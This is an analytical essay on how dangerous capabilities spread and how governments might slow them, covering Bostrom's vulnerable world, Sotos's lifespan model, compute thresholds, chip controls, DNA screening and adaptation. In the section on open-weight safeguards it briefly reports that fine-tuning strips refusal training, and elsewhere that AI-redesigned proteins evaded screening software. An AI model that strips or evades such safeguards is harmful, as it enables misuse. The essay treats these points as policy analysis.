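Bostrom also argues that making people less violent would do little to reduce the risk. Nobody knows whether a future black ball would need one willing person, a hundred or a million, and he treats each tenfold step in that number as about equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the residual's old and new sizes. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers about a third of one tenfold step. If the uncertainty spans three to six steps, the risk falls by only 5%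 to 10%, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

The first step is the weakest because it concerns technologies that nobody has invented. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such a technology is extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a range.

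Nielsen argues that an easy route to destruction could exist even though nobody has ever hit on it by chance. He reasons that chance explores only a tiny part of what is possible, even over billions of years, whereas someone who understands the physics can search directly for the dangerous arrangement. He imagines a planet covered in grains of magnesium under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire and would find the idea absurd, until they learned enough chemistry to start one that burned the whole surface. The example shows that surviving so far does not rule out such a route, but it is not evidence that Earth has a similar weakness.

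### Sotos and Turchin

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos calculates how long a civilisation could last if many of its members could end it. He extends the one-year formula to y years. If each of E actors has a yearly probability P of triggering the disaster, the civilisation survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(E × y). Setting this to one half gives a median lifespan of about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

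E counts only actors who can both obtain the weapon and deliver enough of it to end civilisation. For nuclear weapons, Sotos estimates E at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. He focuses on biotechnology because any intelligent species would want to cure its genetic diseases, and the same knowledge could be used to cause disease. To estimate how large E could become, he searched the medical literature and found about 180,000 people who had written five or more articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

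*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) puts the number of capable actors into Sotos's equation. If each of 180,000 people had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median lifespan would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 people it would be 251 years. The median is the point at which the cumulative risk reaches one half, and Sotos suggests planning for much lower probabilities. With 10,000 people and a one-in-ten-million chance each per year, the median is about 700 years, but the cumulative risk reaches 1% after only ten years.

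These lifespans are only as reliable as the guesses for E and P. Writing five articles on genetics does not make someone able to end civilisation, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms today. If P were one in a billion instead of one in a million, the 3.8-year lifespan would become about 3,800 years.

Sotos also offers the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no other civilisations among so many stars. With a million actors and a P of one in a billion, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses a different method, inferring from the absence of contact that civilisations typically last at most about 5,000 years. That limit relies on optimistic assumptions about how often intelligent life appears. If intelligent life is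 rare, civilisations could last much longer and still find no others, so the absence of contact is poor evidence that widespread technology destroys them.

Shovelain and Turchin object that Sotos keeps the number of actors constant, although technological civilisations change quickly. Sotos does give a version with growth, in which a median lifespan of 600 years falls to about 190 if E grows by 1% a year, but he warns that endless growth becomes absurd. In Shovelain and Turchin's model, the number of actors grows exponentially, so the cumulative chance of catastrophe rises from negligible to near certain within what they call a "dangerous decade", which might begin in the 2020s. They add that, given how wealth is distributed in America, halving a price would triple the number of people who can pay it.

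In the worked example, the risk rises from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years, which is too fast. The calculation multiplies the current number of actors by all the years since the start, as if every actor had been there from the beginning. The number of actors is also described as doubling every two years, but the formula behind the figures doubles it every 1.4 years. With a true two-year doubling, the same rise would take between 16 and 17 years. In another version, the danger posed by each actor also grows, and catastrophe becomes almost certain within a single doubling. This happens because the formula lets a probability exceed 100%. The draft contains an unanswered query about this problem.

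The general point holds despite these errors. If N is constant, dividing p by a thousand makes the expected wait a thousand times longer. If N doubles every year without limit, the same reduction adds only about ten years. Since real adoption curves flatten, the two models differ mainly in how many capable actors there will be when growth stops.

### Harm by people who mean well

The risk grows with the number of actors even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) apply the same formula to this case in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose N people could each take some step, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each will do so only if they judge it beneficial overall. Their judgements contain random errors, so a harmful step still happens if even one person overestimates its value by enough. This becomes more likely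 as N grows.

In one example, a step has a true value of −1, and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good. With four people, the chance that someone takes it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%. The 16% figure is thousands of times higher than any plausible figure for deliberate mass murder, so a handful of capable people is enough to create a serious risk. Background checks for violent intentions wouldn't identify the people who make this mistake.

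Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept the secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues, who use this as a historical case, think it may be too soon to judge the decision to publish. Thomas Austin made a clearer mistake in 1859, when he brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, as many other people could have done. He reportedly said they could do little harm, but they became a national plague.

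Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They could vote, or each could demand stronger evidence before acting. By their calculation, four people who can't confer should each act only if they estimate the value to be above 1, instead of above 0. In the example, that cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to about 9%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until a conference had discussed its safety.

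One objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret American papers on the Vietnam War. They concede that applying their principle throughout history might not have made things better, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier scholars were often too obedient for other reasons. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. The objection is strongest where others can correct a mistake, as with a bad theory, and much weaker for something that reproduces, like rabbits or a virus.

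### Where the assumptions fail

Some actors are more dangerous than others. If 100,000 actors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of attacking each year, there is a 37% chance of a year without an attack. If one of them is certain to attack and the rest never would, the average chance per actor is the same, but an attack is certain. Sotos concludes that differences between actors make his lifespan estimates a best case. This is true if the actors differ from one another, but uncertainty about a chance they all share has the opposite effect. If that shared chance is equally likely to be zero or 2 in 100,000, the chance of a year without an attack rises from 37% to 57%.

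A more serious problem is the assumption that every actor makes a fresh random choice each year. Willingness to commit mass murder may be closer to a lasting trait. If one person in a million has it, a group of 180,000 has a 17% chance of including anyone who does, and a group without such a person would stay safe until its members changed or new ones joined. In Sotos's equation, a p of one in a million per year gives a group of that size an even chance of disaster within four years. The real risk probably lies between these two cases, since people can become ill, angry or radicalised.

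People who want to cause harm may also be less likely to have the skill to do it. Learning to make a dangerous germ takes years of work among colleagues, which may deter or expose many of those who would misuse the skill. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive, but its biological attacks failed. If motive and skill are related in this way, the protection weakens as the technology gets easier to use. Suppose 1,000 experts each have a 1 in 10 million chance of carrying out an attack, and simpler tools then give the same ability to 99,000 other people, each with a 1 in a million chance. The number of capable people rises 100-fold, but the chance of an attack rises almost 1,000-fold.

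*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) cites a 2020 calculation by Sandberg and Nelson in which actors' abilities are very unequal. In that calculation, making several steps towards a biological attack easier raised the chance of success because it shortened the chain of steps. The paper's assessment, which it describes as subjective, is that ESM3, an AI model of proteins, could ease four of the seven steps considered.

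Actors do not always decide independently, and this can make attacks either less or more likely. People who act together provide fewer separate chances of an attack. If 100,000 actors belonged to 100 groups of 1,000, and each group attacked as one with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, the yearly chance of any attack would be 0.1%, compared with 63% if all the actors decided independently. But if a group did attack, 1,000 attacks would come at once. Imitation can make further attacks more likely. Bostrom expects that one successful attack would give the idea to others who could do the same, so p would rise after the first.

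A first attack might also lead governments to impose controls. Shovelain and Turchin think smaller catastrophes may come before larger ones and stop technological growth, making the risk self-limiting. But they add that if the number of actors grows very fast, several smaller disasters could happen at once and together amount to a global one. Bostrom doubts that controls would arrive in time. The superpowers kept most of their nuclear weapons even though everyone had accepted the danger of nuclear war for decades. He also thinks the warning before a new danger could be as short as hours or days. The nuclear comparison isn't quite fair, because the governments that had to give up the weapons were the ones that wanted them. Governments have more reason to agree on keeping the means of mass destruction from private individuals.

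The strongest evidence against the pessimists is how rarely individuals or small groups have killed people on a very large scale. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's paper, that he had yet to see any data showing that small groups are becoming more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person working alone can't kill more people than someone could have 2,000 years ago. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, found that the lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But a Kalashnikov was about as lethal per dollar as a nuclear weapon, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He saw no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

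The absence of past attacks does not settle what will happen if access spreads. Suppose no small group has carried out a catastrophic attack in 30 years. This rules out a yearly risk above about 10% with 95% confidence, but it can't separate the number of capable actors from how likely each one is to attack. A world with thousands of capable actors who have no wish to attack would produce the same record as a world with willing attackers who lack the means. If there were almost no capable actors for most of those 30 years, the record provides almost no evidence about how likely a capable actor is to attack.

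## Slowing the spread: which restrictions hold, for how long and at what cost

The record of past attacks can't show how dangerous wide access to a technology would be, so governments have to decide whether to restrict it before they know. Some restrictions limit the capability frontier by stopping people from building a more powerful version, while others limit access by stopping some people from getting a version that already exists.

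| Control | What it limits | What it leaves alone | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on powerful nuclear tests | Frontier | The spread of simpler bombs | A state that tests anyway |
| Pause in training larger AI models | Frontier | Copying of existing models | A developer that doesn't join |
| Export ban on armed drones | Access | The exporter's own drones | Another seller |
| Screening of DNA orders | Access | What established laboratories can do | Suppliers that don't screen |
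| Withholding a model's weights | Access | The developer's next model | A leak, or a rival that publishes an equal model |
| Ban on selling AI chips to a country | Access to chips, and so that country's chance of reaching the frontier | Models that people there can download | Smuggling, or another chip maker |

### A limit on one kind of growth leaves the other running

If every leading AI company stopped training more capable models tomorrow, dangerous capabilities would still spread. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so if open-weight developers kept up their pace, anyone could download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models within about that time. Prices would keep falling after that. The pause would keep the worst possible attack from getting worse, but more people would become able to carry it out.

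Suppose governments locked away every existing model but let the leading developers carry on. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months, it would be eight times as long after one year and 64 times as long after two, even with no new users. A thief who stole one of those later models, or a government that abused one, could do far more harm than today.

Governments rarely limit the most advanced technology. Trager writes that "arms control does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful". He thinks the bans on chemical and biological weapons were easier to agree on because some powerful countries had other weapons they considered more effective. After eight years of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human operator, governments barely managed in December 2021 to agree on ten more days of discussion.

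For autonomous weapons, Trager therefore favours something like the nuclear regime, in which a few states keep the technology and offer security guarantees to those that forgo it. Another option he gives is to ban only the cruder versions that many actors could build. The leading states would have a reason to enforce either rule, because it would protect their advantage, but neither rule would stop their weapons from improving. He also argues for acting early, because once a powerful actor lets the technology spread, destroying existing weapons and suppressing the know-how is much harder than preventing the spread would have been.

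### What decides how long an access restriction lasts

Falling costs weaken any restriction that works by making a capability more expensive. Under the time-to-afford formula, if the cost falls tenfold a year, a control that raises the price tenfold delays rich and poor buyers alike by only a year.

A physical chokepoint can hold for much longer, as it did for fissile material, but only while the suppliers agree to restrict sales. The American pause on selling Reaper drones to the United Arab Emirates achieved little once Turkey was willing to sell drones instead.

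A single leak can end the secrecy of anything that people can copy. Suppose five companies each hold a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing control of it, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak is 23% within a year and passes one half after 2.7 years. With twenty such companies, it passes one half after about eight months. Real secrets have lasted from about a week, for LLaMA, to more than five years, for EternalBlue.

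Whichever of these causes takes effect first ends the restriction. A company with excellent security can still lose control of a capability when a rival publishes an equally good model.

### Compute thresholds

Several laws treat the amount of compute used to train an AI model as a rough sign of danger, so that regulators can identify dangerous models before release. Kembery (2024), in the Cambridge dissertation *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, gives two reasons for this. Large training runs cost so much that few companies can attempt them, so regulators have few companies to watch. Before a model is finished, its developer also knows roughly how much compute the training will use, which gives regulators time to act.

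The European Union presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as National Law Review explains. New York uses the same two figures as California.

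| Law | Training compute | Developers with the main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | All providers of such models | August 2025 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | January 2027 |

The two American laws mostly require disclosure. Large developers must publish how they handle catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York's law originally went further, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, however little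 compute that took. Lawmakers removed both provisions in March 2026. The remaining requirements give the public more information about frontier AI but do little to limit who gets access to it.

### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

The same number of training operations produces a better model every year. If training methods improve threefold a year, matching a 2024 model that took 10²⁵ operations will take about 1.2 × 10²³ in 2028, or 1/81 of the European line. If they improve sixfold a year, it will take almost 1,300 times fewer operations than in 2024. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years. On that trend, matching the best models of 2024 would, by 2029, cost about as much as a family car.

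Developers can also get more out of a model without a larger training run. *Beyond Training* (2026), citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. A developer can adapt a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge an existing model, or use more compute each time the model runs. None of the legal thresholds the paper surveys attaches duties to the compute used to run a model. California and New York do count compute used for later adjustments towards a model's total, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training. The same paper quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

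Kimi K3 suggests that compute thresholds can miss capable models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, by Epoch AI's estimates, no released Chinese model had crossed 10²⁶ operations as of 20 October 2026. If these estimates are right, Kimi K3 is not a "frontier model" under either American state's law, even though it completed AISI's 32-step network attack. The largest Chinese training runs, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, do exceed the European threshold.

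Growing budgets push more models above the line, even as efficiency gains push dangerous models below it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed it. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about 4.1-fold a year and assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of all training compute. In their simulations, the largest single run used between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

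| Threshold | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 0 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ operations | 0 | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Each year adds more models than the last, but the total grows more slowly than an exponential. The median count for 10²⁵ rises 1.96-fold in 2025 but only 1.41-fold in 2028.

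Kumar and Manning tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every true count fell inside their intervals, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the model to the same years. Their data come from a list of notable models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for models far behind the frontier. The forecast counts models rather than companies. One developer can release ten models above the line, so 165 models could come from a few dozen actors or fewer.

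A regulator could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That suits an agency with a fixed staff, but the rule would stop covering each model as it fell behind the frontier, which is often when more people are getting hold of it. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations would be no less dangerous once someone trained another with more than 10²⁶, but the rule would no longer cover it.

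The European Commission must amend its compute threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. California's technology department must review its definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Either way, raising the threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable but misses more of the capable small models, while lowering it brings in hundreds of models that may pose little risk. Compute is better used as a first filter for deciding whose models get tested for specific dangerous abilities.

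### Chips as a chokepoint

AI chips are the nearest thing in AI to fissile material because they are physical and countable, and very few companies can make the best ones. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States began to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and China still can't buy the most advanced of either, according to an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

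The controls seem to have limited Chinese compute more than Chinese capability. The largest Chinese training runs use at most a fifth as much compute as the American runs above 10²⁶ operations. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer with a fifth of the compute would be about a year and a half behind. If they become six times as efficient, it would be about eleven months behind. But AISI and CAISI found that the best Chinese open-weight models were only four to eight months behind in 2026. Distillation, published research or errors in the compute estimates could explain the difference. Nobody can observe what the lag would have been without the controls.

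Chip controls also limit how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which matters for harms that grow with scale, such as simultaneous attacks on hundreds of companies. The controls do much less to stop a small group, which needs only a few rented machines to run a model someone else has trained.

Chips also leak, though more slowly than files. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, so the scale of smuggling is poorly known. The government that controls a chokepoint can also reopen it. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let the American company Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than earlier rules had allowed.

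### Screening DNA orders

Commercial suppliers of synthetic DNA give governments another place to check. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. Ordinary customers hardly notice, so screening preserves most of the technology's benefits. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of suppliers, has screened voluntarily since 2009.

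Voluntary screening leaves gaps. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled a test order they should have questioned. The screening software also needs updating as design tools improve. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could get past it. An update then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

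At the start of 2026, the United States, Britain and the European Union did not legally require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. In the United States, a 2024 White House framework told researchers with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order of May 2025 called for a replacement within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. Early in 2026, senators introduced a bill that would require suppliers to screen. Britain's guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but they need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Careful suppliers therefore bear a cost that careless competitors can avoid, which is a good argument for a legal requirement.

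A requirement to screen DNA orders would still lose force if laboratories switched to machines that make DNA on their own benches. The American framework of 2024 also tried to cover the makers of those machines. Bostrom would instead have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, which would turn an open market into a chokepoint.

### Safeguards inside open-weight models

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so the training offers little protection once anyone can download them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of altered models without safeguards are available on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI delayed the release of its gpt-oss models in 2025 for more safety tests, in which its staff fine-tuned them to perform malicious tasks. The staff concluded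 that gpt-oss did not add substantially to the danger from models already available. Within months, users had made hundreds of versions without its safeguards.

Under its test, OpenAI considers how much worse off the world would be after one more release. That is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer compares its model with the most dangerous one already available, releases that each add a little danger can together add a lot. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that set stricter conditions for more capable models and allow only verified users to access some of them.

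Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less knowledge to unlock. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and AISI tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood, and filtering did not measurably reduce their ability in other subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

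The result is encouraging for biology, but it has limits. The models were tiny by current standards, and 300 million tokens is about a fifty-thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used for V3, so a well-funded attacker could try much harder. Filtering also removes only facts that a model would otherwise learn from text. It probably works less well for hacking, because finding flaws in code takes much the same skill as writing or repairing programs, and developers want models that can program.

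In a third technique, tamper resistance, developers train the model so that later attempts to restore a dangerous ability fail. One method published in 2024 withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning in its inventors' tests, but another team then showed that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat it. A safeguard's inventor can test only a limited number of attacks, while people who have downloaded the weights can keep trying for as long as they like. Özcan and colleagues note that some such methods also damage useful abilities, but they think it is far too early to dismiss them.

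### China's draft export ban

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting tools that find software flaws would require a licence if their performance exceeds a specified level. The draft would also ban exports of methods for giving disease-causing microbes new abilities.

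Exporters would also need a licence for the weights, code or design of the largest models. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked among the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and none above the compute threshold. The parameter threshold fits Chinese models better because developers with few chips often build very large models with few active parameters. A developer could avoid that threshold by designing a model with just under two trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the draft more narrowly, as covering large models only if they were trained on data that China classes as important.

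A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said such tools could threaten the security of humanity if non-state actors acquired them, the state-run Global Times reports in *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That concern is about access, but much of the draft export controls protects China's commercial advantages, and the draft treats open publication generously. It exempts technology already in the public domain, and open-source releases could get automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models online. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

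Publication has continued. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies while the ministries finish the rule. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). In late November, Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled.

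Some developers nevertheless became more cautious. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, although Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open-weight models. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the model's weights in August.

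This is good evidence that spread depends partly on decisions, because all these companies could have published stronger hacking models, and copying would have cost them nothing. It is weaker evidence that the draft caused the change. Z.ai's review came two months before the draft, and developers spend months on a model, so Tencent and Moonshot may have started earlier or made a late adjustment. Alibaba may have commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself. American companies had also been restricting their strongest hacking models without such a ban.

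The change may not last either. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of how much ability the developers removed. Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, told them that leaving offensive material out of training balances cost and effectiveness but is "not perfect". Anyone who downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can still use them. Any developer that publishes a stronger model would undo the restraint of the others.

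### What restriction costs

Every restriction on access also keeps a technology from people who would use it well, and they are nearly always the great majority. Open-weight models give start-ups, teachers and governments tools that they might otherwise lack, and let independent researchers examine how a model behaves. Knowledge of viruses that could help an attacker also helps people who make vaccines. Regulators tend to underestimate this loss because the products that a restriction prevented are much harder to see than an attack. A developer that decides on its own to publish tends to give too little weight to the danger, because it gets the customers and the credit while strangers bear most of the risk.

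Some controls burden far more people than others. Screening turns away only a few orders. Withholding a model's weights affects everyone who wanted to modify it, though they can still use it online. Banning the technology denies it to everyone. If several controls would delay misuse by about the same time, the narrowest is best. Even a narrow control may not be worth much if a rival is likely to publish the same capability within a few months.

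Restriction also concentrates power. If only three companies may hold the most capable models, fewer actors could misuse them, but those three gain an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders cannot easily check how they use the models. Kembery cites the concern that over-regulation could entrench some actors and values at the expense of others. The American laws reduce this danger by placing their main duties on companies with high revenue, and New York exempts universities. However, this leaves a small company with a dangerous model under fewer obligations.

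The same thing can happen between countries. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions were later lifted, according to Boston 25 News. While they were in place, one government could decide whether the rest of the world could use these models. China's draft would have a similar effect if it made foreigners rely on Chinese online services instead of copies they could keep. Countries disadvantaged by such a rule have a strong motive to build their own models, and some will have the money to do it.

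Concentrating a technology in a few hands can also make the worst outcome worse. Trager warns that autonomous weapons might help a government tighten its control over its own people. A rule that allows only governments to have these weapons protects citizens from armed groups but leaves citizens more exposed to the state.

### Watching the users

The more capable actors there are, the more people governments have to watch, and if everyone could cause mass destruction, governments would have to watch everyone. Bostrom argues that a civilisation where mass destruction was easy could survive only with very effective "preventive policing", meaning that the state monitors people closely enough to stop almost any individual or small group before they act.

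Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour in the recordings, and officers check what it flags. He doesn't recommend building this now. He warns that a despotic government could use it to make itself impossible to remove, and that creating the capacity is a risk even if nobody intends to use it. But if a technology existed that let any one of thousands of people destroy a city, he thinks going without such surveillance would be worse.

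Critics can dispute that small groups are becoming more destructive, and Hanson, for example, had seen no data showing that they are. Critics can also argue that permanently giving up privacy is a large sacrifice for protection against a technology that may never exist. Defenders of monitoring reply that the system takes years to build, while the warning might be only hours or days.

The system might also work badly. Suppose that, at Bostrom's figure of one in a million, 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would use such a weapon, and that the software detects 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 7,920 dangerous people and about eight million harmless ones, so only about one flagged person in a thousand would be dangerous. Officers in every country would have to investigate everyone flagged there quickly enough to prevent an attack. If even one country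 refused, a germ made there could spread everywhere.

The monitoring staff would also be capable of causing harm. The Soviet Union, which watched its citizens closely, ran one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, in breach of a treaty it had signed. Surveillance of individuals does not stop a government from running such a programme, and it could hide one by silencing the people who would report it.

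Police already face a much milder version of the problem. Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, which a company runs and can monitor. With open-weight models, no developer sees the requests. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that the UK clarify how its investigatory powers apply to such models before their criminal use becomes routine. Without a developer's records, investigators would have to examine suspects' own computers or the servers they rent. Checks on a few suppliers, such as companies that sell DNA or rent out large numbers of chips, would intrude on far fewer people than powers to do this, but these checks work only while capable actors still need those suppliers.

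## Using the delay: defence and adaptation before a capability is common

Most restrictions on access eventually fail, but many delay a technology's spread, and defenders can use that time to reduce the harm it will do once it has spread. Patching computers or vaccinating a population reduces the damage an attack does, even though the attacker's capabilities stay the same.

### Toner's case against non-proliferation

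Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, applied this idea to AI in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new germ, that some people would try, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely keep such AI from spreading.

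Her reason is that the cost of matching a fixed capability keeps falling, so a policy restricting it has to cover more people every year. She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Even with a real chokepoint, enforcing nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy, and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*.

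Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests lengthening it by having developers keep the newest models private for a time, which delays attackers, and by improving forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which lets defenders start earlier. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known germs. The laboratory trial that summer found no large benefit to novices, so she may have dated it too early, but preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late.

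She also says the strategy could fail. Several threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. The second case would leave no buffer, because everyone would gain the capability on the same day. Her argument covers misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control. She still thinks chip export controls are useful for limiting who can reach the frontier.

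### What supporters of restriction reply

Toner was answering Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for "rogue actors" to cause catastrophe. According to Toner, they want governments to track advanced chips, companies to lock down the weights of dangerous models, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse.

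Supporters of restriction have a strong reply to her. Societies usually adapt by trial and error, as banks learn to stop a fraud after losing money to it. That is a poor method if the first failure could kill millions. Falling costs will eventually end a restriction, but one that holds for five years still gives defenders five years to prepare.

Toner agrees with much of this. She reports that many people who call for non-proliferation say, when she presses them, that they want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long a restriction can last without unacceptable drawbacks and how long defences take to build. It is sharpest for attacks so harmful that even one success would be too many.

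### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has spread to a given extent. It treats adaptation as a complement to controls on development and access.

Adaptive measures can avoid, defend against or remedy harm. Against an attack that locks a hospital's computers, police can avoid harm by arresting gangs before they strike, technicians can defend by repairing the flaws the attackers need, and managers can prepare a remedy by keeping backups and paper procedures so that treatment can continue. In terms of the expected loss N × p × S, avoidance lowers p, the chance that each capable actor attacks. Defence can lower N, the number of capable actors, because some actors' tools no longer work. A remedy lowers S, the severity of a successful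 attack.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, develop responses and put them into effect. A government that is slow to finish one round may start the next with outdated information.

### When a delay is long enough

A buffer helps only if defenders can deploy a defence before attackers get the capability. If attackers get it L months after it first appears, and forecasters give F months' warning of that first appearance, a defence that takes D months to deploy is ready in time when D is less than F + L.

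Most defences arrive gradually, so it also matters how many people they protect by the deadline. AISI measured lags of four and seven months for hacking. Suppose owners repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every month. After four months, 6% are still vulnerable, and after seven, fewer than 1% are. If owners repair half of them only every six months, 63% are still vulnerable after four months and 45% after seven. Three extra months of restriction therefore protect about 5% of the computers that were vulnerable at the start in the fast case, 18% in the slow case, and none if nobody repairs anything.

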